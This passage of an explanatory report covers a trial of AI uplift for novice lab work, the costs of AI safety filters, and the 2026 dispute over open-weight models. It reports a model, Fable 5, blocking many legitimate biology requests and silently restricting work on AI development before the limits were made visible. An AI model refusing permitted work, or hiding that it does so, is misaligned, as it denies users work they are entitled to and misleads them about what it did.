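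Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). At growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55 percent of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on nearly every intermediate step. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

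The ordinary internet was a fairly good substitute for an unrestricted AI model in 2025, at least for novices doing laboratory work, but the evidence for this is limited. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks, so even the participants who succeeded did not show that they could do the whole job alone. However, a real attacker might spend years on the job and recruit help.

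Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in its last weeks. The trial also left out trained biologists, who might ask better questions and notice wrong answers. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices a virologist's skills, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

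Officials who run an interlock program can count thousands of arrests, discover that supervision is lax and correct it. But AI developers can't wait for a series of pandemics to learn whether their safeguards work, so they have to rely on trials like this one and on attacks by their own testers.

### Costs to legitimate users

The risk of a catastrophe can justify many more false alarms than the risk of a drunk trip can. The federal specifications for interlocks allow a device to miss one drunk start in 20 but allow no false alarms in 20 sober starts. Anthropic made the opposite choice for Fable 5. It knew its biology filters would block many legitimate requests and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic.

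The restrictions mostly burden biologists, who have done nothing wrong. But a blocked request may still get an answer from a less capable model, which is less disruptive than a car that won't start. The seat-belt interlock on the gearshift was more popular than the one on the ignition for a similar reason.

Hidden limits caused more anger. Fable 5 also restricted work on developing advanced AI models, and at first users couldn't see when it did so. Fortune (2026) reports sharp criticism from much of the AI community, including safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Anthropic apologized and made the limits visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms. Sony BMG, which had also angered customers with a hidden restriction, recalled its discs, while Anthropic kept the limits.

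Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost much business over the complaints. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), companies kept paying premium prices despite the backlash over cost and restrictions. Customers will put up with a restriction on a product that has no equal, as many players do with Denuvo. That becomes less likely as other models catch up. Mozilla's September report lists a model that scores two points below Fable 5 on a general index and costs 30 percent as much.

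Someone who dislikes an open-weight model's refusals can download an altered copy and has little reason to campaign against them. But every needless refusal adds to the demand for altered copies, and the people who make those copies also supply users with worse motives. Developers therefore have both safety and commercial reasons to keep refusals narrow. Filtering training data should annoy fewer people, since O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, though a biologist would notice the difference.

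### The dispute over releasing weights

In July 2026 another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, set off a debate over whether the United States should ban Chinese open-weight models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). The best-known defense of openness is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organizations had signed by August 3. Willison reads it as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on open-weight models in general (2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

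The signatories argue that open weights let organizations adapt a model to their needs and control their own data without depending on one provider. Outsiders can examine the model and find its weaknesses, and defenders need abilities comparable to attackers'. Closed models can also fail, in ways that outsiders can't detect. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a similar point, citing an incident that OpenAI disclosed that July involving its own models during an internal test of hacking ability.

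Mozilla describes people using open models for things no company would sell them, such as speech recognition for the Māori language and an app that diagnoses sick cassava plants without a phone signal. Benefits like these don't depend on knowledge of dangerous viruses, so filtering out that knowledge would leave them largely intact.

AISI accepts many of the benefits of open weights, which some of its own safety research depends on. It objects that nobody can undo a release, whereas a provider can withdraw a dangerous hosted model the next day. The signatories of Microsoft's letter concede that developers can't control weights once they are released, but don't think this justifies a ban.

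A developer who wrongly holds back a harmless model loses some months of its benefits and can release it later, but one who wrongly releases a dangerous model can never correct the error. This difference is a strong reason for caution with a model that might help someone cause a pandemic, but a weak reason to withhold one that is no more capable than models people can already download.

Both sides have a commercial interest. Nvidia and Amazon, which signed the letter, sell the chips and computing power that people need to run open-weight models, while Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to hosted models. But their positions are closer than they appear. Anthropic says it has never called for a ban on open weights and wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. So far the US government has not imposed a general ban either. Zhou reports that by mid-October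 it had not blacklisted Chinese developers of open-weight models, although some procurement bans restrict official use.

The signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms", and they and Anthropic probably disagree mainly over what counts as a demonstration. If a test before release counts, both could support much the same rule. But a rule that requires someone to be hurt first would come too late for a model that nobody can withdraw.
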